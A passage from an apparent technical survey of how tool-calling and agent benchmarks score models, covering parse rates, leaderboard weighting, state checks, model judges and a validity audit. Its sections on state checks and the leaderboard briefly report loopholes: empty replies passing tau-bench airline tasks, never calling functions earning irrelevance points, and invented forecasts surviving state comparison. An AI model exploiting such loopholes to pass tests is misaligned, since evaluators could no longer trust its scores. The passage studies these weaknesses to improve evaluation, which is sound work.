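| Score | Zero-shot, all | Zero-shot, parsable | Examples, all | Examples, parsable | Fine-tuned, all | Fine-tuned, parsable |
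|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 7.3% | | 89.4% | | 99.4% | |
| Function selection | 7.2% | 98.5% | 88.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Argument names | 7.0% | 95.2% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Argument values | 6.1% | 83.7% | 68.1% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Mean F1 | 5.3% | 71.8% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Exact match | 4.7% | 64.0% | 46.8% | 52.4% | 80.7% | 81.2% |

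The averages over parsable outputs suggest that the zero-shot model's problem was writing output a program could read. When its output was parsable, it almost never missed a needed function, and its exact-match rate was higher than with examples. Kavathekar and colleagues concluded instead that the model struggled to choose the right functions and arguments. Adding examples raised overall exact match from 4.7% to 46.8% entirely because more outputs were parsable. Fine-tuning, unlike adding examples, raised exact match among parsable outputs, from 52.4% to 81.2%.

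With examples in the prompt, the random characters lowered the average exact-match rate by 13.0 points. The fall in the parse rate from 89.4% to 72.7% would have lowered it by 8.7 points if the parsable outputs had stayed as good. The other 4.3 points came from worse calls in the outputs that still parsed.

On the phone-type device, the two averages rank the two versions of DeepSeek-Coder differently. With examples, 40 of 100 outputs matched exactly, compared with 32 after fine-tuning, and the researchers concluded that examples worked best there. But only 60 outputs parsed with examples and 41 after fine-tuning, so 67% of the parsed outputs matched with examples and 78% after fine-tuning. With so few tasks, chance could explain either difference. Still, someone who could repair the format, for instance with constrained decoding, might prefer the fine-tuned version, while someone who had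 to use the outputs as they were would prefer examples.

### When the parsable outputs are the easier cases

DeepSeek-Coder's conditional zero-shot rate of 64.0% covers 367 outputs, while the 52.4% rate with examples covers 4,469, so the difference does not mean that the model chose better calls without examples. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% margin of error on the smaller group is only about five points. The requests behind the 367 outputs were probably easier. A request that needs one call with two short arguments leaves few chances to misplace a bracket or get a value wrong.

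If all 367 requests also led to parsable output with examples, and the model again got 235 of them right, it must have got 2,105 of the other 4,102 right, or 51.3%. The average could therefore have fallen because it now included harder requests, even if the examples had no effect on the easy ones. Part of the decline could also be real, for instance if the model copied values from the examples. Comparing the settings only on requests for which both outputs parsed would separate the two explanations.

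Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) show in *Beyond Fluent Generation* how uneven the parsable group can be. They gave five models, each with under two billion parameters, 100 prompts, 20 for each of five tools. Every prompt named the tool and stated all the values, so the models mostly had to copy them into JSON. A recovery program removed formatting marks and parsed the text between the first opening and last closing curly brackets.

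When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose its most probable next token, 75 of its 100 outputs parsed and all 75 were fully correct, so its conditional score is 100% and its unconditional score is 75%. The 25 that did not parse were all 20 weather requests and five of the 20 web searches. The conditional score therefore includes no weather calls and would mislead a developer building a weather assistant.

When the same model ran with random sampling, which sometimes picks a less probable token, the number of parsable outputs rose to 83, of which 79 were correct. Fourteen of the 20 weather requests now succeeded. The unconditional score rose from 75% to 79%, while the conditional score fell from 100% to 95%. The four-point gain could easily be chance, but the fall in the conditional score partly reflects weather calls that the average had previously left out.

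Which outputs count as parseable depends on the parser. Shahriar and Mastoi also parsed the raw text of all 1,000 responses without recovery, and only five were valid JSON, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling. With that strict parser, the run that scored 100% would have no conditional score because none of its outputs would parse.

An unconditional score, which counts unparsable outputs as wrong, can be just as misleading about what a model knows as a conditional score, which leaves them out. Berriche and colleagues scored the same Gemma-4 outputs at 100.0% conditionally and 0.2% unconditionally. The 100.0% came from two questions, and the 0.2% reflected how rarely the original benchmark's parser could read the model's answers. When they reran the model with standardized prompts and settings, and used a language model to extract and judge the answers, it scored 70.9%.

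Researchers who have only the original outputs can still calculate limits on the exact-match rate that a better parser would give if it recovered every failed output. The lower limit is the unconditional average, which assumes that none of the recovered outputs were correct. The upper limit adds the share of unparsable outputs to that average, which assumes that all of them were. For DeepSeek-Coder, the range is 4.7% to 97.4% zero-shot, 46.8% to 57.4% with examples, and 80.7% to 81.3% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore outperforms examples whatever the failed outputs contained, but the zero-shot range is too wide to show much about the model's ability.

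### Unparsable calls that count as abstentions

A scorer can also treat an unparsable output as a decision not to call any function. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests how models handle variations in tools and requests, tries to parse each output using several notations for a call. If none fits, it records an empty list and classifies the error as an omitted call. The output still scores zero on a task that needs a call, but the error analysis counts a formatting error as a decision not to call a function.

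On an irrelevance task, where no available function fits, the empty list is the correct answer, so the same rule would count a broken call as a correct abstention. This problem came up in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, a GitHub discussion of the Berkeley leaderboard's tasks from real users. A contributor pointed out that irrelevance tasks made up about half of that dataset, and that including them in the overall score would "unfairly" help weak models whose output the leaderboard could not decode. If exactly half the tasks were irrelevance tasks, a model that never wrote a readable call would score 50%, while one that abstained correctly on 30% of them and got 60% of the other tasks right would score 45%.

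*ASA* counts an output as a call if it contains the marker that opens one, even if the output cannot be parsed, so a malformed call is not scored as an abstention. A scorer can likewise count an opening bracket followed by a function name as a call, and a reply in ordinary prose as an abstention.

### Reporting both averages

Researchers who count failures as zero usually do so to keep the denominator fixed. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this because a model could otherwise raise its score by declining hard questions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) follows the same rule on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, so an output that causes a syntax or runtime error gets zero correct calls and its task stays in the total. Counting failures as zero is the better choice for a headline score, because an application can't use a call it can't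 parse.

Excluding unparsable outputs from the score can be hard to justify. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from accuracy because they reflect faults in the model, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition, rather than faults in the parser. That is a reason to count them as wrong, though the exclusion probably had little effect there, since the parser failed on only 1.3% of 500 responses in a manual check. But in one vulnerability-scoring benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, keeping the unparsable answers and giving them the worst possible score lowered the results of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

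Some studies use both rules, which a reader who skips the appendix could easily miss. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if formal mathematics expresses the intended meaning, leaves parsing failures out of precision, recall and F1 but counts them as wrong in accuracy. A model that answered half the questions, all correctly, would have an F1 of 1 and an accuracy of 50%.

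Failures of the test system should be treated differently from failures of the model. In another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, the output limit was five tokens, below the hosting service's minimum of 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scorer searched the error messages for answers and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Evaluators should rerun such requests, or leave them out of both averages and report how many they excluded. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* reports these failures separately and decides which tasks are eligible without looking at the outcome, so tasks can't be dropped because a model got them wrong.

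For function calls, a benchmark should give the unconditional average as the main result, with the parse rate and the conditional average beside it. Any two of these determine the third, but readers should not have to work out which average a table contains, as readers of *Small Models, Big Tasks* must. The benchmark should also name the parser and keep the raw outputs so that other researchers can rescore them under a different rule.

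## How published benchmarks combine the scores

A benchmark may score function names, arguments, whole tasks and abstention, but readers usually want one number per model. Some benchmarks report the scores separately and let readers weigh them. Others combine them with fixed weights, and the choice of weights can determine which model ranks first.

### What each benchmark counts

Seal-Tools, TaskBench and NESTful all report one F1 score for the functions a model chose and another for the arguments it supplied. Seal-Tools and TaskBench cover tasks that need several tools, and NESTful covers chains of calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues used the same two scores to test IBM's Granite model, while Song and colleagues chose stricter, all-or-nothing scores for CallNavi. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, checks whether other companies host those models properly, and Google Cloud provides four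 metrics for customers to test their own applications.

| Benchmark | Can the output be read? | Functions | Arguments | Whole task | Order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, single-turn | Unreadable output fails | Within the whole-task check | Within the whole-task check | Pass or fail | Not scored |
| Berkeley, multi-turn | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score | State and results right after every turn | Order of turns is fixed |
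| Granite tests by Abdelaziz and colleagues | No separate score | F1 | F1 | List of function names matches exactly | Counts in the exact match |
| CallNavi by Song and colleagues | Share that parses | List of names matches exactly | All function and argument names right | Everything matches the reference | Counts |
| Seal-Tools | Share in the right format | F1 | F1 | None | Not scored |
| TaskBench | None | F1 | F1 over names, and over names with values | None | F1 over links between tools |
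| NESTful | None | F1 | F1 | Whole sequence of calls right | Counts |
| Moonshot | Share of calls that fit the schema | F1 on whether to make a call at all | None | None | Not scored |
| Google Cloud | Valid or not | Name matches or not | Share of names that match, and of names with values | None | Not scored |

Averaging Google Cloud's metrics can rank a useless call above a good one. In the running example of the Paris forecast, if matches are counted as a share of the reference's three arguments, a call with the wrong date scores 1 for validity, 1 for the function name, 1 for the argument names and 0.67 for names with values. A call that leaves out the unit scores 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.67. The first call is useless and the second is good, but their averages are 0.92 and 0.83.

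Moonshot's test needs no stored answers because it compares other hosts with Moonshot's own service. Suppose this service makes a call on 500 requests and another host on 450, with 400 requests in common. Precision is 400/450, recall is 400/500, and the call-trigger F1 is 0.84. Neither this F1 nor the schema accuracy depends on which function the host's copy of the model called or which city it gave as an argument. That is acceptable in a test for hosting faults, such as a broken parser, but the scores are a poor measure of how good the model is.

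*System 1 agents* (2026), which presents a method for fast agents that run locally, reports the counts behind each score, so readers can do their own weighing. Its test has 1,645 requests that need a tool and 307 that no tool fits. These are the results for two Nvidia models, the larger without reasoning and the smaller with it:

| Model | Right tool | Correctly declined | Argument values right | Requests fully correct |
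|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | 94.0% | 54.7% | 91.0% | 79.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 60.5% | 97.4% | 56.6% | 61.4% |

The larger model has a large lead because five in six requests need a tool. If only half did and each model's rates stayed the same, the smaller model would lead 76% to 69%, assuming every correct refusal counts as fully correct. The smaller model's argument score is low mainly because all the values in a request count as wrong when the model does not call the right tool.

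### The Granite tests

In 2024, Abdelaziz and colleagues wanted to compare function-calling models on datasets outside the Berkeley leaderboard. They could not use the Berkeley checker, because some of these datasets lacked arguments or argument types. They reported four scores instead:

- F1 over function names
- F1 over argument names and values
- the longest common subsequence of function names, which gives credit for calls in the right order
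- exact match, which requires all the function names in the right order

They kept text-overlap scores for replies to users.

On four sets of tasks that tested only function names, the subsequence score was within 0.03 of F1 for all nine models, so the two scores were nearly redundant. Exact-match scores were much lower. Granite averaged 0.74 on F1 and 0.43 on exact match, so it often chose most of the right functions without getting the whole list right.

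The other scores sometimes ranked models differently. On a set of home-search tasks from ToolBench, NexusRaven had the highest F1 for function names, 0.92 to Llama-3-70B's 0.91, but its F1 for arguments was much lower, 0.65 to 0.86. On another set, Command-R had a higher function F1 than NexusRaven, 0.69 to 0.68, but a lower exact-match score, 0.23 to 0.27. This second reversal is weak evidence because differences this small amount to only a few tasks.

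Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. In June 2024, Granite and Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 tied on the Berkeley leaderboard with an overall score of 84.71%. Gorilla was better at writing calls, scoring 89.4% to Granite's 84.1% under AST matching, but it recognized irrelevant functions 61.3% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Granite. On the other datasets, Granite had an average function F1 of 0.87 and Gorilla 0.55. Abdelaziz and colleagues attribute this gap to Gorilla's training data, which resembled the Berkeley test set.

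### CallNavi

CallNavi has 729 questions from ten business areas, such as banking and aviation. For each question, the model must choose from all the functions in the area, up to about a hundred. Easy questions need one call, medium questions need several, and hard questions need calls that depend on the results of earlier ones.

The three scores are increasingly strict. Syntax validity requires the output to parse, structural accuracy requires the right functions and argument names, and the AST match requires the whole call to equal the reference. The last two are computed after the JSON repair described earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.993, 0.887 and 0.711 respectively, so most of its errors were in outputs that parsed.

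A fourth score, for choosing functions, comes from a separate prompt that asks only for function names, so it is not part of this sequence. Under that prompt, Phi-3.5 got the names right on 56.2% of the questions. When asked for full calls, it wrote parsable output 0.4% of the time and never matched the reference. Because the two scores describe different outputs, dividing one by the other would not show how well a model fills in arguments after choosing the right function.

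Song and colleagues average the AST match in two ways, over all questions and over the three difficulty levels, and the two averages rank the models differently. Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 matched 52.4% of the easy questions, 0.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Llama 3.1 70B matched 29.6%, 19.1% and 9.4%. Over all questions, Gorilla leads by 32.9% to 24.5%, because 456 of the 729 questions are easy. When the three levels count equally, Llama leads by 19.4% to 17.6%.

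CallNavi also measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Song and colleagues ran each question five times and calculated a stability score:

- stability = (a − b) ÷ (N − b)

Here N is the number of runs, a is how often the most common output appeared, and b is how often the second most common appeared. Five identical outputs score 1. A split of four to one scores 0.75, three to two scores 0.33, and a tie scores 0. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had almost the same AST match, 0.711 and 0.710, but mini was much more stable, scoring 0.855 to GPT-4o's 0.674.

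A model can have a high stability score and still give wrong answers. Phi-3.5 had the highest stability score, 0.909, with an AST match of zero. Stability is useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy, but adding it to an accuracy score would reward models for repeating their mistakes.

### The Berkeley leaderboard's four versions

The Berkeley leaderboard combines more kinds of test than any of these benchmarks, and its overall score has changed meaning as it has grown. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the package page of the project that runs the leaderboard, lists four versions:

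- **Version 1** has curated single-turn tasks, known as "non-live". A "simple" task offers one function and needs one call. A "multiple" task offers several functions and needs one call. A "parallel" task needs several calls to one function, and the weather request is a "parallel multiple" task.
- **Version 2** adds "live" single-turn tasks, with functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users.
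- **Version 3** adds conversations with several turns.
- **Version 4** adds agentic tasks, in which the model searches the web or manages a memory, and tests of sensitivity to format.

The later versions test tasks that models still do poorly on. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did well on single-turn calls but struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results.

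The multi-turn part has 800 tasks in four categories of 200, all variations on the same scenarios. The base category gives the model everything it needs, and another adds a long context. The other two are the missing-function and missing-argument conversations described earlier. *Asking Earns Nothing* describes the scoring. A scripted user reads out fixed lines, and after each turn a program compares the state of the simulated system with the reference state. It also checks that the model has obtained every result the reference calls returned. A task fails if any scored turn fails, so longer tasks are harder to pass, as with exact match.

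### The weights in version 4

The package page does not give the weights. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of another evaluation tool that runs the leaderboard's tasks, lists them as 40% for agentic tasks, 30% for multi-turn tasks, and 10% each for live tasks, non-live tasks and abstention. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) adds that the agentic score is a plain average of web search and memory. This gives:

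- overall = 0.2 × web search + 0.2 × memory + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six group scores for GPT-5.2. Combining them with this formula gives 62.9%, matching the paper's overall score.

The leaderboard also averages differently within each group. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, give every category score for the small model Granite-4.1-3B, and the averaging rules follow from their figures. The numbers of tasks come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*:

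| Group | Tasks | Weight | Averaging within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | Four categories count equally |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | All tasks pooled |
| Irrelevance | 1,124 | 10% | Non-live set (240) and live set (884) count equally |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | Four categories count equally |
| Memory | 465 | 20% | Three memory systems count equally |
| Web search | 200 | 20% | Two settings count equally |

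Another 16 tasks test whether the model makes any relevant call, but they do not count towards the overall score.

A task's influence therefore depends heavily on its group. One web-search task is worth 0.1 points of the overall score, more than 13 times as much as a live task. Tasks within the same group can also differ in weight. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the leaderboard's score for simple tasks is the mean of its scores for Python, Java and JavaScript. Each of the 50 JavaScript tasks so counts eight times as much as each of the 400 Python tasks.

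The weights are still defensible. If the leaderboard pooled all its tasks, live and non-live calls would make up about half of the score and web search only 4%, so the score would be a poor measure of how well a model works as an agent. But the weights reflect a judgement about which abilities matter, and a developer whose application needs different abilities may reasonably disagree.

### Overall scores and single-call scores

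Dong and colleagues compared several models on version 4 in October 2026. The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The last row shows Qwen3-8B after the researchers trained it to recover from errors during long tasks.

| Model | Non-live | Live | Irrelevance | Multi-turn | Memory | Web search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 61.4 | 65.0 | 81.0 | 73.2 |
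| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 88.7 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.4 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 45.4 | 23.9 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 35.4 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Agent-Reflex training | 88.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 47.1 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 52.9 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 8.3 points higher than GPT-5.2 on non-live tasks and 10.5 points higher on live tasks, but 22.5 points lower overall. Web search alone accounts for 13.7 points of that gap. Single-turn scores are the better guide for an application like the weather assistant, which makes a few independent calls and never searches the web, but they are nearly irrelevant for a research assistant that runs for an hour.

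Training changed the overall score in the same uneven way. Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's overall score by 12.5 points, 7.5 of which came from web search, while its non-live score fell slightly. The trained model wrote single calls about as well as before, which a reader could not tell from the overall scores alone.

Qwen3-235B's low score on the curated (non-live) tasks looks like the result of a fault in the test. The model scored 37.4% on these tasks, while its much smaller sibling scored 90.2%. Yet it scored 68.9% on live tasks, which are usually harder. A likely cause is a mismatch between the model's output format and the program that reads it. If the model had matched its sibling on the curated tasks, its overall score would have been about 53%.

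A model that never calls a function earns all 10 of the irrelevance group's points, and models that can barely call functions come close. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested Goedel-Prover, a model specialized in formal mathematical proofs. It got 10.75% of the simple Python tasks right and about 95% of each irrelevance set. By the formula, it would earn about 9.5 points overall from irrelevance and about one from all its live and non-live calls together. After a little further training on proofs that use tools, it got 93.5% of the simple Python tasks right, but its score on the non-live irrelevance set fell from 95.8% to 21.7%. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also found nearly perfect abstention scores for models that failed even simple calls.

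### Before comparing two published numbers

Two published scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark and use the same categories, averaging rule and matcher. The prompts, the call format and the software that runs the model should also be similar. A difference in any of these can easily change a score by more than the 0.7 points that separate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

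The benchmark version matters most for the Berkeley leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led it in June 2024 with 90.0% overall, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 73.2% in the table above. The score is lower because the benchmark changed, not because the model got worse. In 2024 the overall score covered only single-turn tasks, which now make up 30% of it.

The overall score also depends on whether the researchers ran every category. The leaderboard's software counts a skipped category as zero in its summary scores, so leaving out web search limits the overall score to 80%. Pötzsch and colleagues excluded web search because it needs an outside service, but their results still list a web search score of 1.0% for Granite-4.1-3B and include it in the model's overall score of 37.8%. *ImproveAnyTask* drops web search and divides the remaining weighted sum by 0.8, which would change that overall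 score to 47.0%.

An excluded category can also affect a comparison within one study. Pötzsch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their own data and on an older dataset, ToolRM, four times on each. The average score was 37.0% with their data and 36.0% with ToolRM. About 0.3 points of that difference came from web search, the category they had excluded.

Averages with the same label may combine different scores. *Small agents should know what their tools do* leaves out web search and memory and does not report the official overall score. Its "BFCL" average covers nine columns in one table and four in others. A function score from a test with three available functions is also not comparable with one from CallNavi, where the model may have to choose among a hundred.

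A benchmark can keep its name when its scorer changes. For example, *UniACE* also uses its language-model judge instead of comparing system states on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks.

A model's score also depends on the format in which it writes its calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested 14 models on 309 of the leaderboard's tasks, once with JSON calls and once with short programs that call the functions. On average, accuracy with programs was 14.1 points lower than with JSON in the two parallel categories and 10.0 points higher on live tasks that offer several functions. The better format therefore depended on the mix of tasks. With 309 tasks, a score near 80% has a margin of error of four or five points.

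Software and prompts can matter even more. *Asking Earns Nothing* cites an experiment in which changing only the adapter, the program that connects the model to the test, raised one model's version 4 score from 0.00 to 0.96. In the paper's own experiment, adding one line to the prompt that told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions raised its score on tasks with a missing value from 31.5% to 45.0%.

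In the same study, GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% on the 800 multi-turn tasks without the added line, while Dong and colleagues measured 48.5% for the older GPT-5.2. The newer model may be worse at these tasks, or the two teams may have run the test differently. Finding out which would require running both models with the same software and prompts.

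## How far the scores agree with whether the task was done

A call-level score, such as the exact-match rate or F1 over calls, measures how closely a model's calls match the stored reference calls. It shows whether the user got what they asked for only if the reference calls are right, no other calls would work equally well, and a model that makes the right calls also uses their results properly. Any of these conditions may not hold.

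### When a match is not the same as success

Reference answers contain mistakes, like the one in ConFETTI that looked up the wrong account balance. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes KOPA-Bench, a set of 145 tasks on live Korean government services. An expert who had not written the tasks checked all of them and found errors in seven (4.8%). The team then ran the reference calls, had a model answer from the results, and compared its answers with the stored ones. Leaving aside the model's own mistakes, 80% of the tasks passed at first. The team corrected the rest, but benchmarks that skip such checks probably keep their errors.

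Many tasks also have several good solutions. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the reference call is `fillTank(amount=20)`. A model that calls `fillTank(amount=10)` twice leaves the tank equally full, but neither call matches the reference. The library by Arora and colleagues lets a benchmark store several valid routes. The scorer then picks the route that best matches the output, so Arora and colleagues call the result an optimistic measure, not independent evidence of success.

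Conversely, a model can make the reference call and still fail the task. If it calls `fillTank(amount=20)` and then `fillTank(amount=10)`, a scorer that checks only for the reference call will find it, although the tank is now too full. Exact match would catch the extra call, but not a mistake in the reply. If a model makes all three calls for the weather request correctly and the forecast for Lyon is rain, but the model tells the user that Lyon will be dry, every call-level score is still perfect.

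### Comparing the final state

A state-based check scores the final state, whichever calls produced it. The best-known example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent under test must follow a written company policy and use tools that read and change a database. Afterwards a program compares the database with the expected one using a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the contents changes. It can also check that the agent's reply contains certain information, such as a price. Under such a check, both ways of adding 20 units to the tank would pass, and adding 30 would fail.

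The database does not show calls that only read information, so a model that set the umbrella reminder and made up both forecasts would pass. It also doesn't show the steps the agent took. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) criticizes τ-bench for overlooking policy violations and errors in the flow of the conversation.

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing, because some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the database should then stay as it is. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

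Zhu and colleagues also recommend that a state check accept every state that a successful agent could reach. This is difficult when the policy is unclear. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows a change of cabin on any reservation. It does not say whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight. Some agents do so and others refuse. Both choices are defensible, but the benchmark accepts only one.

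Cao found gaps of this kind behind seven of the 50 airline tasks. The gaps remained after a review, described in *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which people simulated each task and then refined its instructions. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% at the others. Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 did only about five points worse on the seven than on the others. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi would grow from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

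Cao personally judged which choices were defensible, and the seven tasks may also be harder for other reasons. But the maintainers of the next version, τ³-bench, independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. They changed individual tasks but not the policy, so one task now allows the upgrade before the change and another forbids it. Cao found two gaps in the retail policy but no affected tasks, because the shop's tools reject the doubtful actions.

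### Having a model judge the transcript

A language model can read the whole transcript and judge whether the agent did what the user asked. Unlike a database comparison, it can assess forecasts, replies and unexpected ways of doing the task. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks, gives GPT-4o the request, the agent's calls, shortened tool results and the final reply. GPT-4o also receives a reference sequence of calls, but must treat it as only one possible solution.

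The success rate in that study is the number of complete and partial successes divided by the number of readable verdicts. Output (b), which omits the Lyon forecast, could therefore count as much as a perfect answer. Dropping unreadable verdicts also changes which tasks are averaged, as dropping unparsable calls does, although here the unreadable output comes from the judge rather than the agent.

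Agreement with task success also depends on what the judge has to decide. *ToolTurns* tests agents on conversations with three linked requests. One judge decides whether the agent fully met each request. Others rate the conversation on five qualities, including consistency and efficiency, and the quality score is a weighted average of these ratings. GPT-5.4 mini had a slightly higher quality score than Claude Opus 4.8 (0.817 to 0.809), although its task success was 13.3 points lower.

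### Simulating the state when no real system exists

A state check needs a working system behind the tools, which is expensive to build. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*. Their team at PayPal replaced the system with language models and presented the method in the industry track of ACL 2026, a leading conference on computational linguistics. It works as follows:

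1. A scenario file sets out the user's goal, the starting data, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. If the user wants to add $100 to a balance, the expected balance is $100 higher.
2. One model plays the user, and others play the tools and return results that fit the scenario.
3. After each tool call, a state tracker, which is another model, infers from the conversation what the database would now contain. The simulated tools read from this inferred state.
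4. At the end, a judge model compares the inferred state and the agent's replies with the scenario.

Chuang and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between the judges and human experts, which seems to be an average over three questions. Agreement was 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had made something up, 94.7% on whether the simulated user had, and 82.7% on the question that decides the score, whether the agent had met the goal.

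The 82.7% agreement reported by Chuang and colleagues may be too high. They describe it as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, but no whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%. The figure does match 124 out of 150, and 50 conversations give 150 comparisons if each pair of raters is counted separately. In that case, all three raters would have agreed on only 74% of the conversations.

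People also checked the state tracker on 50 steps and found it right on 92%. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, while an OpenAI model still ran the simulation, lowered the five agents' scores by 5 to 12 points. The best agent, based on GPT-5, fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. But the five agents ranked in the same order in all three set-ups tested, so the method seems better at ranking agents than at estimating how often they succeed.

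### The 2026 validity audit

State checks and model judges can be wrong too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran one model on each of four benchmarks. Three experts read the transcripts of 496 tasks, including the tool results and state changes, and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

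| Benchmark | How it reaches a verdict | Model tested | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database comparison and checks on replies | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks which reference claims the answer covers | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | AST matching and state checks | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
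| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the transcript | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents on large collections of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The two benchmarks with model judges had a higher combined disagreement rate (22%) than the two with fixed rules (16%). But the rates differ more within each pair than between the pairs, so a checker's quality seems to matter more than its type.

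τ²-Bench scored an agent as failing Task 7 even though the agent had completed the task. The customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. However, the benchmark required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. The audit lists this task under Retail although it concerns flights, so its records may also contain mistakes.

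In task 10, by contrast, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human colleague without returning anything. The agent still passed because the benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain why this was the expected result, but the pass would have been right if the shop's policy required the transfer.

Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in an average score. Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight were wrong failures and three were wrong passes, so the official score was only 4.5 points too low. The audit does not give this split for the other benchmarks.

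The 20.0% for the Berkeley leaderboard is weak evidence about AST matching on single calls. The audit's breakdown of failures comes from 50 multi-turn tasks, which use state checks. The leaderboard marked 25 of them as failed, 20 for a state mismatch and five because the model gave an empty response. Some mismatches were real, such as a required action the model left out, but others came from differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the request. The 200 reviewed tasks may include single-turn tasks, but the audit gives no separate rate for them.

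LiveMCPBench scored the same set-up anywhere from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 complete runs of its 95 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the result of every task were an independent random draw with a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. So either the results on many tasks are close to random, or something, such as a tool outage, affects the results of many tasks at once.

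Some of this variation comes from the scorer. In each run, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task, and a second model call judges the transcript against that list. The same answer can therefore be judged against a strict list in one run and a lenient one in the next. But the agent also behaved differently from run to run, and the audit didn't separate the two causes. Doing so would require judging the same transcripts repeatedly.

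The audit is also limited because each rate comes from a single model, and another model would make different mistakes and expose different faults in the checker. The experts spent a total of 89 hours on the review, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three read every transcript, each averaged less than four minutes per transcript. Vaghasiya and colleagues also don't report how often the experts agreed before settling their differences.

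They also have an interest in the result, because they offer a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It checks the state with fixed rules and uses a model judge only for qualities that rules cannot capture. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts judged successful. However, the experts judged 365 of the runs successful, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and models also differed from those in the audit.

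### Whether call-level scores predict success

Few studies have measured how well call-level scores predict task success. The most direct evidence is in *TerraBench*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), which tests agents on 403 earth-science tasks. The tasks need long chains of tool calls and usually end in numbers. The researchers scored the calls against a reference workflow and the final numbers by how close they were to the right ones, then calculated the correlations between the two:

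| Call-level score | Correlation with the score for the final answer |
|---|---|
| Right tools | 0.359 |
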